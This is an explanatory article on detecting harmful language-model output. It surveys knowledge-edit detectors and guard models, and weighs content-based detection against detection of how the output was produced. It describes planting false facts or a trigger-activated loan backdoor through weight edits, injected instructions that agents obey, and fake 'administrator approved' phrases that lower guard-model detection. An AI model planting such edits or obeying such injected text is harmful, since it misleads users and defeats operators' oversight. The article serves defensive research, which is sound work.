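Models sometimes produce harmful text without being attacked, and *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful model output, distinguishes this unintentional content from the results of deliberate manipulation. If a model makes up the garlic cure by mistake, a search for tampering will find nothing, even though the answer is just as wrong.

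*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), the paper that introduced the detection of knowledge edits, argues for looking for edits instead of harmful content. Fact-checking systems and hate-speech detectors each need a clearly defined objective, their own labelled data and their own models. An edit can plant misinformation, bias or abuse, so a detector that finds edits could cover all of these without anyone having to define them. This would avoid building a detector for every harm, whereas the case for reading only the text is that it avoids building one for every method of producing it.

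### What an edit changes

A language model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Researchers describe such a fact as a subject (the tower), a relation (its location) and an object (Paris). An edit replaces the object, so the model names another city. Ideally, the model also gives the new answer to reworded versions of the question, and its other answers stay the same.

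Developers have legitimate reasons to edit facts in a language model, such as updating the name of Germany's chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz without retraining the whole model. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) groups the editing methods into restricted fine-tuning, learned editors, direct rewriting of weights, and external memories that leave most or all of the original weights unchanged. Two widely used methods, ROME and MEMIT, rewrite weights directly. MEND and MALMEN are learned editors, which use a second network trained to compute the weight changes. Other methods only add text to the prompt.

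Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal a malicious edit. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used ROME to plant misinformation in Llama 3 8B, then tested the model's general abilities. Its score fell from 62.2% to 61.1% on a set of yes-or-no knowledge questions and stayed at 99.6% on school mathematics.

### How edit detectors work

An edit detector needs access to the model as well as its answers. *Has this Fact been Edited?* describes a simple detector that prompts the model with a paraphrase of each suspected fact. It records the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities and the hidden state, which is the vector for the prompt's last token in the model's last layer and the kind of data a probe uses. A small AdaBoost classifier then labels the fact "edited" or "unedited". AdaBoost combines many simple decision trees, each trained with more weight on the examples that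 earlier trees got wrong.

These measurements are useful because some editing methods make a model assign unnaturally high probabilities to the new answers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured this in GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. Before editing, the model gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045. After edits with ROME, it gave the planted answers an average probability of 0.87. In Llama 3.2, the probabilities were tiny before and after editing but still rose about eightfold.

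Labelled data is easy to produce for this task because the researchers make the edits themselves and know which facts they changed. The classifier needed only 126 examples, half of them edited, and examples beyond the first 50 or so usually added little. The table shows the edit detector's F1 scores across two models and two sets of facts.

| Editing method | How it changes the model | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
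|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Rewrites weights directly | 90.7% | 98.0% |
| MEMIT | Rewrites weights directly | 74.2% | 88.7% |
| MEND | Learned editor | 53.6% | 81.4% |
| MALMEN | Learned editor | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| None (control) | No change | 46.2% | 49.8% |

The low scores for MEND are partly due to how poorly the two measurements were combined. In the worst case, using the probabilities alone raised F1 from 53.6% to 73.0%.

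Even the detectors with high scores would raise many false alarms in an audit. The control's precision was close to 50%, which implies that about half the test facts were edited. If so, the best result in the table corresponds to a false positive rate of about 1.4%. An auditor who checked 10,000 facts in a model with ten edits would get about ten correct flags and 140 false ones. The auditor would also have to choose 10,000 facts that included the edited ones, without knowing what the attacker had changed.

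### Training for each editing method

Edit detectors still work well after some changes to the model or the facts being tested. A detector trained on edited copies of GPT-2 XL scored 95% on ROME edits in an instruction-tuned version of the model, compared with 96.6% on the original. Detectors also mostly worked on a different set of facts from the one they were trained on, except with MALMEN edits, where F1 fell to 26% for one model and 7% for the other.

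All these experiments assumed that the defender knew which editing method the attacker had used. In May 2026, Mao and colleagues tested similar detectors on GPT-2 XL. The detectors were highly accurate on ROME and MEMIT edits, and output probabilities alone were enough to detect false facts planted through the prompt. But Mao and colleagues concluded that the detectors needed separate training for each method and did not work well on methods they had not been trained on. This is a serious weakness in a real investigation, where the defender does not know the method.

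Earlier results were somewhat better. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to sort facts into six groups: four kinds of harmful edit, harmless updates, and unedited facts. They used 1,432 labelled examples, four language models and three editing methods. Classifiers trained on one editing method and tested on another kept more than 60% of their usual performance in 111 of 144 comparisons.

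The researchers call this promising, but the 60% threshold is lenient, since a classifier whose F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.51 would meet it. They also appear to count precision, recall and F1 as separate comparisons, so the comparisons probably come from 48 transfers between methods. In 33 comparisons, performance fell to 60% or less of its original level, which is consistent with what Mao and colleagues found.

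Holmov and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why the detectors work. They looked for weights that edits to different facts have in common, and trained a mask that switches off a small share of the weights in an edited layer. On GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10% of the layer's weights made the model prefer its original answer again for 82% of ROME edits not used to train the mask. Across three models and two methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. The edits seem to make later layers attend too strongly to the planted answer, while the original fact remains in the model.

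A detector could learn to recognise this pattern regardless of which fact was edited. But Holmov and colleagues trained separate masks for ROME and MEMIT, so the masks are better evidence of a trace common to many facts than of one common to all editing methods. They did not test learned editors such as MEND, and a detector might miss edits made by a method that avoids the excess attention.

### Finding an edit in the weights

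A defender who has the original model can compare its weights with those of the modified model. But if someone has also fine-tuned the model, many weights will differ for legitimate reasons. Often the original is not available.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, wanted to recover the planted answer from the edited weights alone, without a list of suspect facts. They made hundreds of edits and kept the edited weight matrix (a table of numbers inside one layer) from each. They put each matrix into the model, gave the model the same meaningless input, and trained some of its other weights until it produced the planted answer. After training on 600 examples, the model could often output the planted answer for a matrix that wasn't in the training set.

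For ROME edits, this worked 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. For relations missing from the training examples, such as a new kind of question about a person or place, accuracy was still between 87% and nearly 100%. MEND edits were hard to detect from the model's behaviour, but the planted answer could be recovered from the weights more than 99% of the time. For MEMIT edits, accuracy was 91% on one model and 66% on another.

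The method recovered only 2% to 3% of the answers planted with AlphaEdit, a newer way of rewriting weights. According to the team, this is because AlphaEdit does not make the new answer unusually prominent. Like the other edit detectors, tracing therefore depends on the editing method for its success.

Tracing also rests on the strong assumptions that the defender knows which matrix the attacker edited and has hundreds of example edits to the same model. Each test matrix contained a single edit. Tracing recovers only the object of the edited fact. If the result is "Glasgow", the defender still doesn't know whether the edit concerns an army's headquarters or a singer's birthplace. A separate classifier, choosing among 30 relations, identified the correct one 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3 8B.

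The team's second technique requires no training. Any matrix W can be written as a sum of simpler matrices in order of strength:

W = s₁M₁ + s₂M₂ + s₃M₃ + …, where s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ ≥ …

A ROME edit tends to dominate the first few terms, so dropping them can remove the edit. On GPT-2 XL, dropping the first 11 terms restored the original answer in 94.5% of cases. The best results were about 80% for Llama 3 8B and 63% for Qwen2.5. However, the researchers found the best number of terms to drop by comparing the results with the original model's answers, which a defender would not have.

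Dropping terms can also help show that somebody has edited a model. The team dropped between 0 and 15 terms while models continued 100 unrelated passages. GPT-J, another older open model, produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage with an edited matrix and 1.37 with the original. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 8B, at 1.84 and 1.36. A defender can run this check without guessing the edited fact, but the team tried it only on ROME edits.

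### Harmful or machine-written?

A similar question arises for provenance detectors, which also look at where a text came from. In 2024, Dugan and colleagues argued that detecting misinformation, hate speech and abuse should take priority over detecting machine-written text. They wrote that machine authorship had long been a useful stand-in for harm, but that much machine-written text was by then legitimate.

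The argument for classifying text by its content rather than its origin has become stronger as more people use chatbots. If one machine-written text in 1,000 is harmful, even a perfect provenance detector has a precision of 0.1% as a detector of harm.

In the same tests, a detector trained only on text from GPT-2 caught at least 95% of GPT-2's texts in five subject areas, but rarely more than 60% of the texts from other models. Changing how a model chose its words also made its text harder to detect. Adding a repetition penalty, which discourages a model from reusing words, lowered accuracy by up to 38 percentage points.

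Later researchers disagree about whether provenance detection should be a priority. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) agrees with Dugan and colleagues that detection should target substance, for example through fact-checking. It adds that provenance detectors are becoming less effective, partly because people are starting to write more like language models. But *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) calls reliable provenance detection an urgent priority. As one example, it cites a study which found that at least 15.8% of the peer reviews for a major machine-learning conference in 2024 were written with AI assistance. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) also presents provenance detection as a way to reduce misinformation.

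The peer-review example is convincing because a reviewer may be breaking the rules by using a chatbot even if the review is accurate, so a detector there needs to identify authorship. Machine authorship is still a poor indicator of misinformation. Dugan and colleagues do see some value in knowing that a machine wrote a text, since it suggests what kinds of error to expect and how recent the facts are likely to be. A fact-checker could use this to decide what to look up first.

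### General in one way, specific in another

The table sorts detectors by whether they depend on the production method and whether they depend on a definition of harm.

| | Needs a definition of each harm | Needs no definition of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Works for any production method | Hate-speech detectors, fact-checking systems, guard models | No established example |
| Works for one production method | Li and colleagues' classifier, which sorts edits by type | Edit detectors |

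Guard models belong in the top-left cell even though they cover many harms, because their developers have to define each harm. The top-right cell would hold a detector that catches any harmful text, including kinds nobody has thought to describe.

Edit detectors don't need definitions of harm, but they cannot separate good edits from bad ones. They will probably flag the update about the German chancellor as readily as the garlic cure. Li and colleagues tried to solve this by sorting edits into types, but that required labelled examples of misinformation, bias, offensive content and misleading advice, and therefore definitions of those categories.

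Their results also suggest that most of the classifiers' performance comes from the text. A BERT classifier given only the question and answer had an average F1 of 0.78 across the models and editing methods. Adding the answer's token probabilities raised the average to 0.80, and a classifier that used hidden states instead reached 0.82. The text is enough to recognise most of the groups, because a biased answer reads differently from dangerous advice. Unedited facts were generally the hardest group to classify.

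### Same text, same verdict, different error rates

Even a classifier that reads only the text can have a different recall for each production method, because the methods do not produce the same mix of texts. For a given method,

recall = (share of plain texts × recall on plain texts) + (share of indirect texts × recall on indirect texts),

where both shares refer to the harmful texts that the method produces.

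Suppose a classifier catches 95% of plainly worded harmful texts and 40% of indirect ones. If an ordinary prompt produces plain wording 80% of the time, recall is 84%. If a jailbreak makes the model write indirectly 80% of the time, recall falls to 51%, even though the classifier would still give each text the same score.

It is unclear how large this effect is. The two HateBench teams disagree about whether detectors do worse on jailbroken text. Li and colleagues' text-only classifier provides indirect evidence. For GPT-2 XL, its F1 was 0.82 with one editing method and 0.72 with another, even though the planted facts were the same and the researchers retrained it each time. But for two Llama models, the second method gave slightly higher scores. Li and colleagues did not run the more direct test of trying the text-only classifier on a method it had not trained on.

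Dugan and colleagues' experiments with a repetition penalty show that a technical setting can change a text's style enough to defeat a provenance detector. A hate-speech detector should be less affected, because an insult is still insulting when the model repeats fewer words. But detectors also learn accidental patterns, as the false alarms on GPT-4's swearing showed, and a new way of producing text can add or remove those patterns.

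A classifier can judge live traffic without information about how each text was produced, but its developers need to account for the production method when they collect data. They need harmful and harmless examples from ordinary prompts, several kinds of jailbreak, and altered models. If they record how they produced each test text, they can measure recall separately for each method and add training examples for the methods where recall is low.

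### What method-level detection can add

Some attacks produce no harmful text. Youssef and colleagues describe a bank that uses a language model to decide on loans, and an attacker who has altered the model to approve any application containing a certain trigger. The output may be a single word, "approved", which no policy would class as harmful. Closer reading would not help, because the same word is correct for other applicants. The bank has to examine the model, or test whether irrelevant words change its decisions.

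A method-level detector can also trace many bad answers to one cause. A content-level classifier may flag several similar false medical claims, but it does not show whether they are ordinary mistakes or the result of tampering. If the operator finds that somebody has altered the model, it can replace it and stop the remaining false answers too. This matters most to organisations that download open models from platforms such as Hugging Face, where, according to Youssef and colleagues, nobody verifies what an uploader claims to have changed.

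Edit detection could also catch a false claim that no fact-checking system covers. Another of Youssef and colleagues' examples is the claim that "osteoblasts impede myelination", meaning that bone-forming cells hinder the growth of insulation around nerves. Few people would recognise this as false, and a fact-checking system might find no page that discusses it, in which case it would return "not enough evidence". An edit detector might still detect that the model is unusually confident in the claim.

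That flag would show only that somebody may have changed the model's answer, not that the claim is false. But it would give a human checker a reason to look into an obscure claim that would otherwise seem unimportant. An operator that runs its own model could flag live answers this way, but it would have to monitor hidden states or probabilities constantly.

Youssef and colleagues also argue that existing tests for bias and misinformation may miss edited models, because many look for patterns across a model's answers. This is plausible for an edit that changes one fact, but they do not measure how often it happens. Some edits have wider effects that these tests could detect. In one experiment they cite, editing Llama 3 with a single sentence biased against one gender made it more biased in most other categories too.

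Checking for altered weights does not detect false facts planted through the prompt, because the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Mao and colleagues found that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 adopted more than 90% of the individual facts planted this way. To cover both routes, a defender would need to check the weights and also either the prompt or the output probabilities.

Youssef and colleagues propose that model-sharing platforms verify whether a published model results from the training its uploader describes. This may protect a model's weights regardless of the editing method. If the platform could reproduce the weights from the stated data and settings, it could detect an unexplained change whether it came from ROME, AlphaEdit or an unpublished method. The uploader would have to disclose the training data, and the platform would have to pay to repeat much of the training, so the check is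 more realistic for small fine-tuned models than for large ones.

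## Does a detector work on misuse it was not trained for?

A classifier that uses only the text, and not how it was produced, can still miss kinds of harm that were not in its training data. Scams, malware and false medical advice share little vocabulary with racial abuse, so a hate-speech detector is unlikely to find them. It is less clear how well a broad guard model detects a new kind of harm, or what an operator should do if it performs badly.

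### Hate-speech detectors and malicious prompts

In *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves*, Muhaimin and Mastorakis (2025) ran two existing detectors on five public collections of malicious prompts. A hate-speech detector flagged between 0.8% and 12.2% of the prompts, depending on the collection. Toxic-BERT, which looks for insults, threats and obscenity, flagged between 2.6% and 28.8%. The paper gives overall averages of 1.79% and 4.41%, but its figures for the separate collections imply averages of about 2.1% and 5.4%.

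The paper reports these figures as accuracy, but they measure recall, because the test contained only malicious prompts. They also describe prompts, not model outputs. A polite question about how to exploit weak encryption contains no hate speech, so a hate-speech detector is correct not to flag it. The test shows that an operator cannot use a hate-speech detector to screen for malicious requests in general, but it did not measure how many hateful answers the detectors would have caught.

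The filter that Muhaimin and Mastorakis built caught 98.7% of the malicious prompts. It looks for strings that seem to be encoded and for 550 words, such as "bomb" and "revenge", taken from one of the five collections in the test. The lack of harmless prompts matters even more for this filter, because one this broad may flag many ordinary prompts too.

Even a detector designed for the right task can fail on texts from a different source. In the same test, a simple word-count model for classifying prompts caught 73% to 94% of the malicious prompts in four collections, but only 12% in the fifth.

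### A guard model for conversations, applied to agents

Meta built Llama Guard 3 to find harmful content in conversations. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested it as a check on agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and bank transfers. On 60 tool calls that Ray compiled, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted calls. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark, it flagged 54% of the injected instructions, which attackers hide in material that an agent reads, and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' genuine tasks.

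The false-block rates are similar, so a difference in strictness does not explain the gap. But the samples are small. The 54% is 19 of 35 instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 38% and 70%.

Ray attributes the misses to the list of content harms, which covers only part of what an agent must not do. Missing context probably explains some of them too. The guard model saw each AgentDojo instruction on its own, and an instruction to send money to a certain account is normal if the user gave it. Training on more such instructions would not help, because nothing in their wording marks them as an attack.

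### When training does carry over

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a small prompt classifier tested on four topics left out of its training data. On three of them, the classifier did about as well as a version trained on the full data. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%.

The developers conclude that the classifier learned general signs of unsafe requests. That would also explain the exception, because a request for help with an unfamiliar crime often resembles a request for help with a familiar one, while a request for the full text of a novel looks like any other request for text. An operator can therefore expect some transfer to a new harm if requests for it resemble those the classifier was trained to detect, and much less if they are worded innocently.

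A detector's performance can drop as much on text from a new source as on a new type of harm. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) merged nine public safety collections into GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples in 15 harm categories. They trained guard models on seven collections, then tested them on unused samples from those seven and on the other two. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 for harmful texts fell from 91.3% on the familiar sources to 36.9% on the new ones, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 90.5% to 66.1%.

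The harm categories were the same in both tests. F1 depends on the share of texts that are harmful, so a difference in that share between the tests may explain part of the drop. But it cannot explain why two models that scored almost the same on familiar sources were 29 points apart on new ones.

### Training one model on more kinds of input

One remedy is to keep a single model and broaden its training. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) did this for input formats in *UNIGUARD*. They used each of 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as a prompt or response, then had a language model rewrite it as a longer conversation, a log of one agent working and a log of several agents working together. For example, a request to leak customer data could also appear as a tool call that sends the data out.

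They used these versions to fine-tune the smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters. The training loss has three parts:

- The classification loss penalises wrong verdicts, as in any classifier.
- The contrastive loss pulls together the vectors of different versions of the same case and pushes apart those of different cases.
- The calibration loss penalises confidence that the other versions do not justify. If the model gives one version of a harmful case a 0.95 probability of being unsafe, but the others an average of 0.60, the 0.95 counts as overconfident.

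The table shows F1 on three benchmarks with formats or rules that were absent from UniGuard's training data. PolicyGuard is a guard model trained to detect policy violations by agents, and DynaGuard takes the operator's rules as input.

| Model | Agent logs (ATBench) | Agents under a written policy (PolicyGuardBench) | Custom rules for chatbots (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3% | 59.5% | 13.2% |
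| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| DynaGuard 4B | 60.5% | 59.3% | 75.5% |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% |

PolicyGuard did best on the benchmark that matches its training and almost completely failed on ATBench. UniGuard's results varied much less across benchmarks, and it lost only 0.35 points on average on eight older tests of prompts and responses. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy on the new benchmarks also fell from 43 to 8 percentage points, which helps an operator that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers.

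An F1 score of 65% or 66% means little without the false positive rate, because a program that flags everything would score 67% on a test where half the cases are unsafe.

Most of UniGuard's improvement came from the varied training data. Its average F1 was 45 points higher than the original Qwen3Guard model's. Training on the same data without the two extra losses raised F1 by 32 points.

UniGuard shows that a model can learn to recognise a familiar harm in an unfamiliar format, but Pham and colleagues neither show nor claim that it can recognise a harm it was not trained on. To add a harm to a single model, the developer still has to collect examples of it and retrain. Training on the new examples alone is risky, because single models became worse at sorting harms into categories when Mo and colleagues fine-tuned them on one group of harms after another.

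### Sending each text to a specialist

Mo and colleagues propose RouteGuard, a system that divides the work among five specialist guard models, one each for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, and social risks such as hate speech. A separate model, the router, reads each conversation and lists the specialists that should check it. If the router lists none, the system treats the conversation as safe. Otherwise, each listed specialist identifies any violations in its area, and the system combines their answers.

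On their own subjects, some of the small specialists clearly beat a single model of the same size. In agent safety, the specialist had a macro-averaged F1 of 94.4% for naming the violation, compared with 80.6% for the single model. But the advantage nearly disappeared in the complete system. RouteGuard with an 8-billion-parameter router scored 71.0% across all categories, while one Qwen3Guard-8B model trained on the same data scored 70.5%. The two were almost equally accurate at telling safe texts from unsafe ones.

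Routing errors probably explain some of this, because a specialist cannot flag a text it never receives. If the router forwards 90% of the harmful texts in an area and the specialist catches 90% of those, the system catches only 81%.

On the two unfamiliar collections, RouteGuard's F1 for harmful texts was 66.3%, about the same as Llama Guard 3's 66.1%. It was better at identifying the category of harm, scoring 53.0% against 46.4% with every label weighted equally. Routing is therefore more useful to an operator that treats each harm differently than to one that only wants to block harmful texts.

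RouteGuard's main attraction is that a developer can add detection of a new harm without changing the existing specialists. In the experiment, the researchers trained a specialist for each new area and updated the router on 20% of the data from all areas. RouteGuard kept its earlier abilities better than single models that were fine-tuned on each area in turn. The comparison gives RouteGuard an advantage if the single models, unlike its router, were not retrained on old examples.

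Both approaches also depend on consistent labels. People decided only 12,327 of the labels in GuardZoo, which Mo and colleagues describe as human-annotated. The team accepted the other 20,133 labels because Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku all agreed on them. If all three models made the same mistake on a sample, its label in the benchmark is wrong.

### Models that read the policy

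A guard model with a fixed taxonomy has its rules built into its weights. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes one such model and advises operators with a different policy to relabel the data and retrain. A policy-reading model receives the rules in its prompt with the text to be classified, so an operator can add a category of harm by writing a paragraph. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier for every risk.

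The convenience comes with some loss of accuracy. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model judged texts under several policies at once and got every policy right for 46.3% of them. This measure is strict, since 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy if there were five policies and errors were independent. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the model. Because the model is slow and expensive to run, the company uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its own internal version checks.

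*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested policy-reading models on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. In the easiest policies, each rule applies independently. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only when the user mentions a deadline. In the hardest policies, the rules are written in invented terms, so that a model cannot rely on familiar ideas of harm. The table shows how often each model found exactly the right set of broken rules.

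| Model | Rules shown | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All together | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | All together | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The models judge single rules more accurately than these figures suggest. The easiest policies have 16 rules on average and the hardest have 33, and misjudging one rule makes the whole answer wrong. The rule-level errors imply that GPT-5.5 judged about 96% of individual rules correctly at the first two levels and about 93% at the third. Some of the errors counted against the models may also be mistakes in the answer key, because language models wrote and labelled the test. Experts who reviewed a sample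 agreed with more than 90% of the labels.

Once the policy had exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when it was shown one rule at a time. However, the researchers had already attached the relevant exceptions to each rule, which an operator would have to do for its own policy. The method also needs a separate run for every rule, or about 29 runs per conversation at the middle level. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation and combines routing with policy reading. Its model first picks the applicable policy from a tree that the operator can edit, then judges the text under that policy alone.

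### Does the model use the rules it receives?

A policy-reading model might flag whatever resembles the harmful examples from its training, regardless of the policy. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by deleting the rules that a text had broken and leaving the others in place. The text was then permitted, so the verdict should have changed to "safe". DynaGuard-8B's verdict changed only 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model half its size, changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first.

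*DynaGuard* (2025) reports that its model can handle policies it has never seen. Changing the order of the rules lowered the model's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, which casts doubt on that claim because the order should make no difference. The model may handle some new rules, but a correct verdict does not prove that it reached the verdict by applying the rule.

Later developers have changed the training data to prevent this shortcut. *SingGuard* (2026) pairs the same text with different policies and relabels it for each one, so that the text alone no longer predicts the label. Li, Zhao and Xiao trained their own model on about 40,000 records, varying the list of rules between records. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on their main benchmarks and ran about 11 times faster than a model of the same size that writes out its reasoning. An operator can use a policy-reading model without collecting training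 examples only because its developer has already collected tens of thousands.

### Adding a rule against fake medical endorsements

Suppose a platform wants to remove posts such as "Dr Ortiz of Eastford General Hospital recommends these garlic drops for high blood pressure", when the doctor has said no such thing. The text doesn't show whether the endorsement is fake, so the platform needs a rule that a classifier can apply to the words alone, such as "flag any post that presents a named health professional or institution as recommending a product". A fact-checker can then establish whether the endorsement is real, or the platform can ask the seller for proof.

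The rule also has to address posts that mention an endorsement without making one, such as a denial ("Dr Ortiz never recommended these drops") or a news report warning about the false advertisement. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes missed this distinction and treated a claim that a chatbot had denied or attributed to somebody else as the chatbot's own. The platform must also decide whether "my doctor told me to take them" counts when the post names nobody.

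| Remedy | Training examples of fake endorsements | Other changes | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the single model | Hundreds or thousands, with similar harmless posts | Mix in older training data so that the model keeps its other abilities | Every harm category |
| Add a specialist | About the same number | Update the router with examples from every area | The new specialist, and routing in every area |
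| Use a policy-reading model | None | Write the rule, its exceptions and a few examples | The new rule, and any old rules in the same prompt |

The platform could start using the policy-reading model the same afternoon, but it would not know how often the model was wrong. Suppose staff label 200 posts that break the rule and 3,000 harmless posts about health to test it. The model flags 170 of the 200 (a recall of 85%) and 60 of the 3,000 (a false positive rate of 2%). At those rates, if 0.2% of health posts break the rule, only about 8% of the flags will be correct.

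The staff can also use the labels to improve the rule. Most of the 60 false flags are denials and news reports, so the staff add a sentence exempting both. The model now flags 160 of the bad posts and 15 of the harmless ones. Recall has fallen to 80%, but precision on live traffic should rise to about 24%. The staff need fresh labelled posts to confirm this.

The platform can run two checks without labels. It can delete the new rule and see whether the flags disappear, and it can reorder the rules and see whether the verdicts stay the same. A model that fails either check is not applying the policy reliably, though it may still apply the policy wrongly even if it passes both.

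A sensible plan would be to launch with the policy-reading model, have people label the posts it flags and a random sample of the posts it lets through, and train a dedicated classifier once there are enough labels. Without the random sample, the training data would include none of the bad posts that the first model missed.

### Harms that one text does not show

Some misuse leaves no sign in any single text, so better training on single texts won't help a classifier detect it. "Please pay this month's invoice to our new account" could come from a supplier or a scammer, and a classifier given only that sentence has to score it the same in both cases. The email provider may be able to see that the sender's address is new, or that the same sender wrote to 300 other companies that morning.

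Ray measured how much such context helps, and found that it helped only when the classifier was capable enough to use it. For each of 123 agent tasks, Ray made two records with the same action and wording. In one, the instruction came from the user, who had the right to give it. In the other, it came from untrusted material the agent had read. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and gave the two versions equal scores in the rest. A model with 0.5 billion did not distinguish them in any pair.

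Attackers can also fake context. When Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had approved the request, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven models. The safest signals are records that an attacker cannot write, such as the platform's log of who gave an instruction.

Coordinated posting is a different problem because each post may be harmless and sound sincere. Nobody would remove a single post saying that the tap water in Eastford tastes odd today, but five thousand such posts from accounts created in the same week could start a panic. The evidence of coordination is the age of the accounts, the timing of the posts, and how often the accounts repeat one another. This evidence is not conclusive, since supporters of a genuine petition also paste the same text on the same day, so a person should review the pattern before the platform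 acts.

Harmless parts can also add up to something harmful. In the simplest cases, the operator can catch this with a program that keeps a running total. One of Ray's examples is a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient. If the limit is $1,000, an agent can send $300 three times, but the program blocks a fourth transfer even though it looks like the others. A rule like this needs no classifier or labelled data, and the program applies it without error as long as its records are correct.

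Most combinations are harder to detect by counting. Somebody might split a dangerous chemistry question into ten ordinary ones, and a running total would not expose the plan. A classifier can judge the ten questions together if they are in one conversation, or if the operator links conversations from the same account. If the person spreads them over several accounts, or over chatbots from different companies, no single operator sees all ten together.

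Screening every step of a longer task can also keep an agent from completing it. Ray had the 3-billion-parameter model screen an agent's tool calls in 949 test runs. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the model blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. A smaller rerun included five successful attacks that a test on stored texts could not have predicted. They succeeded only when the screening was on, because a blocked call had changed what the agent did next.
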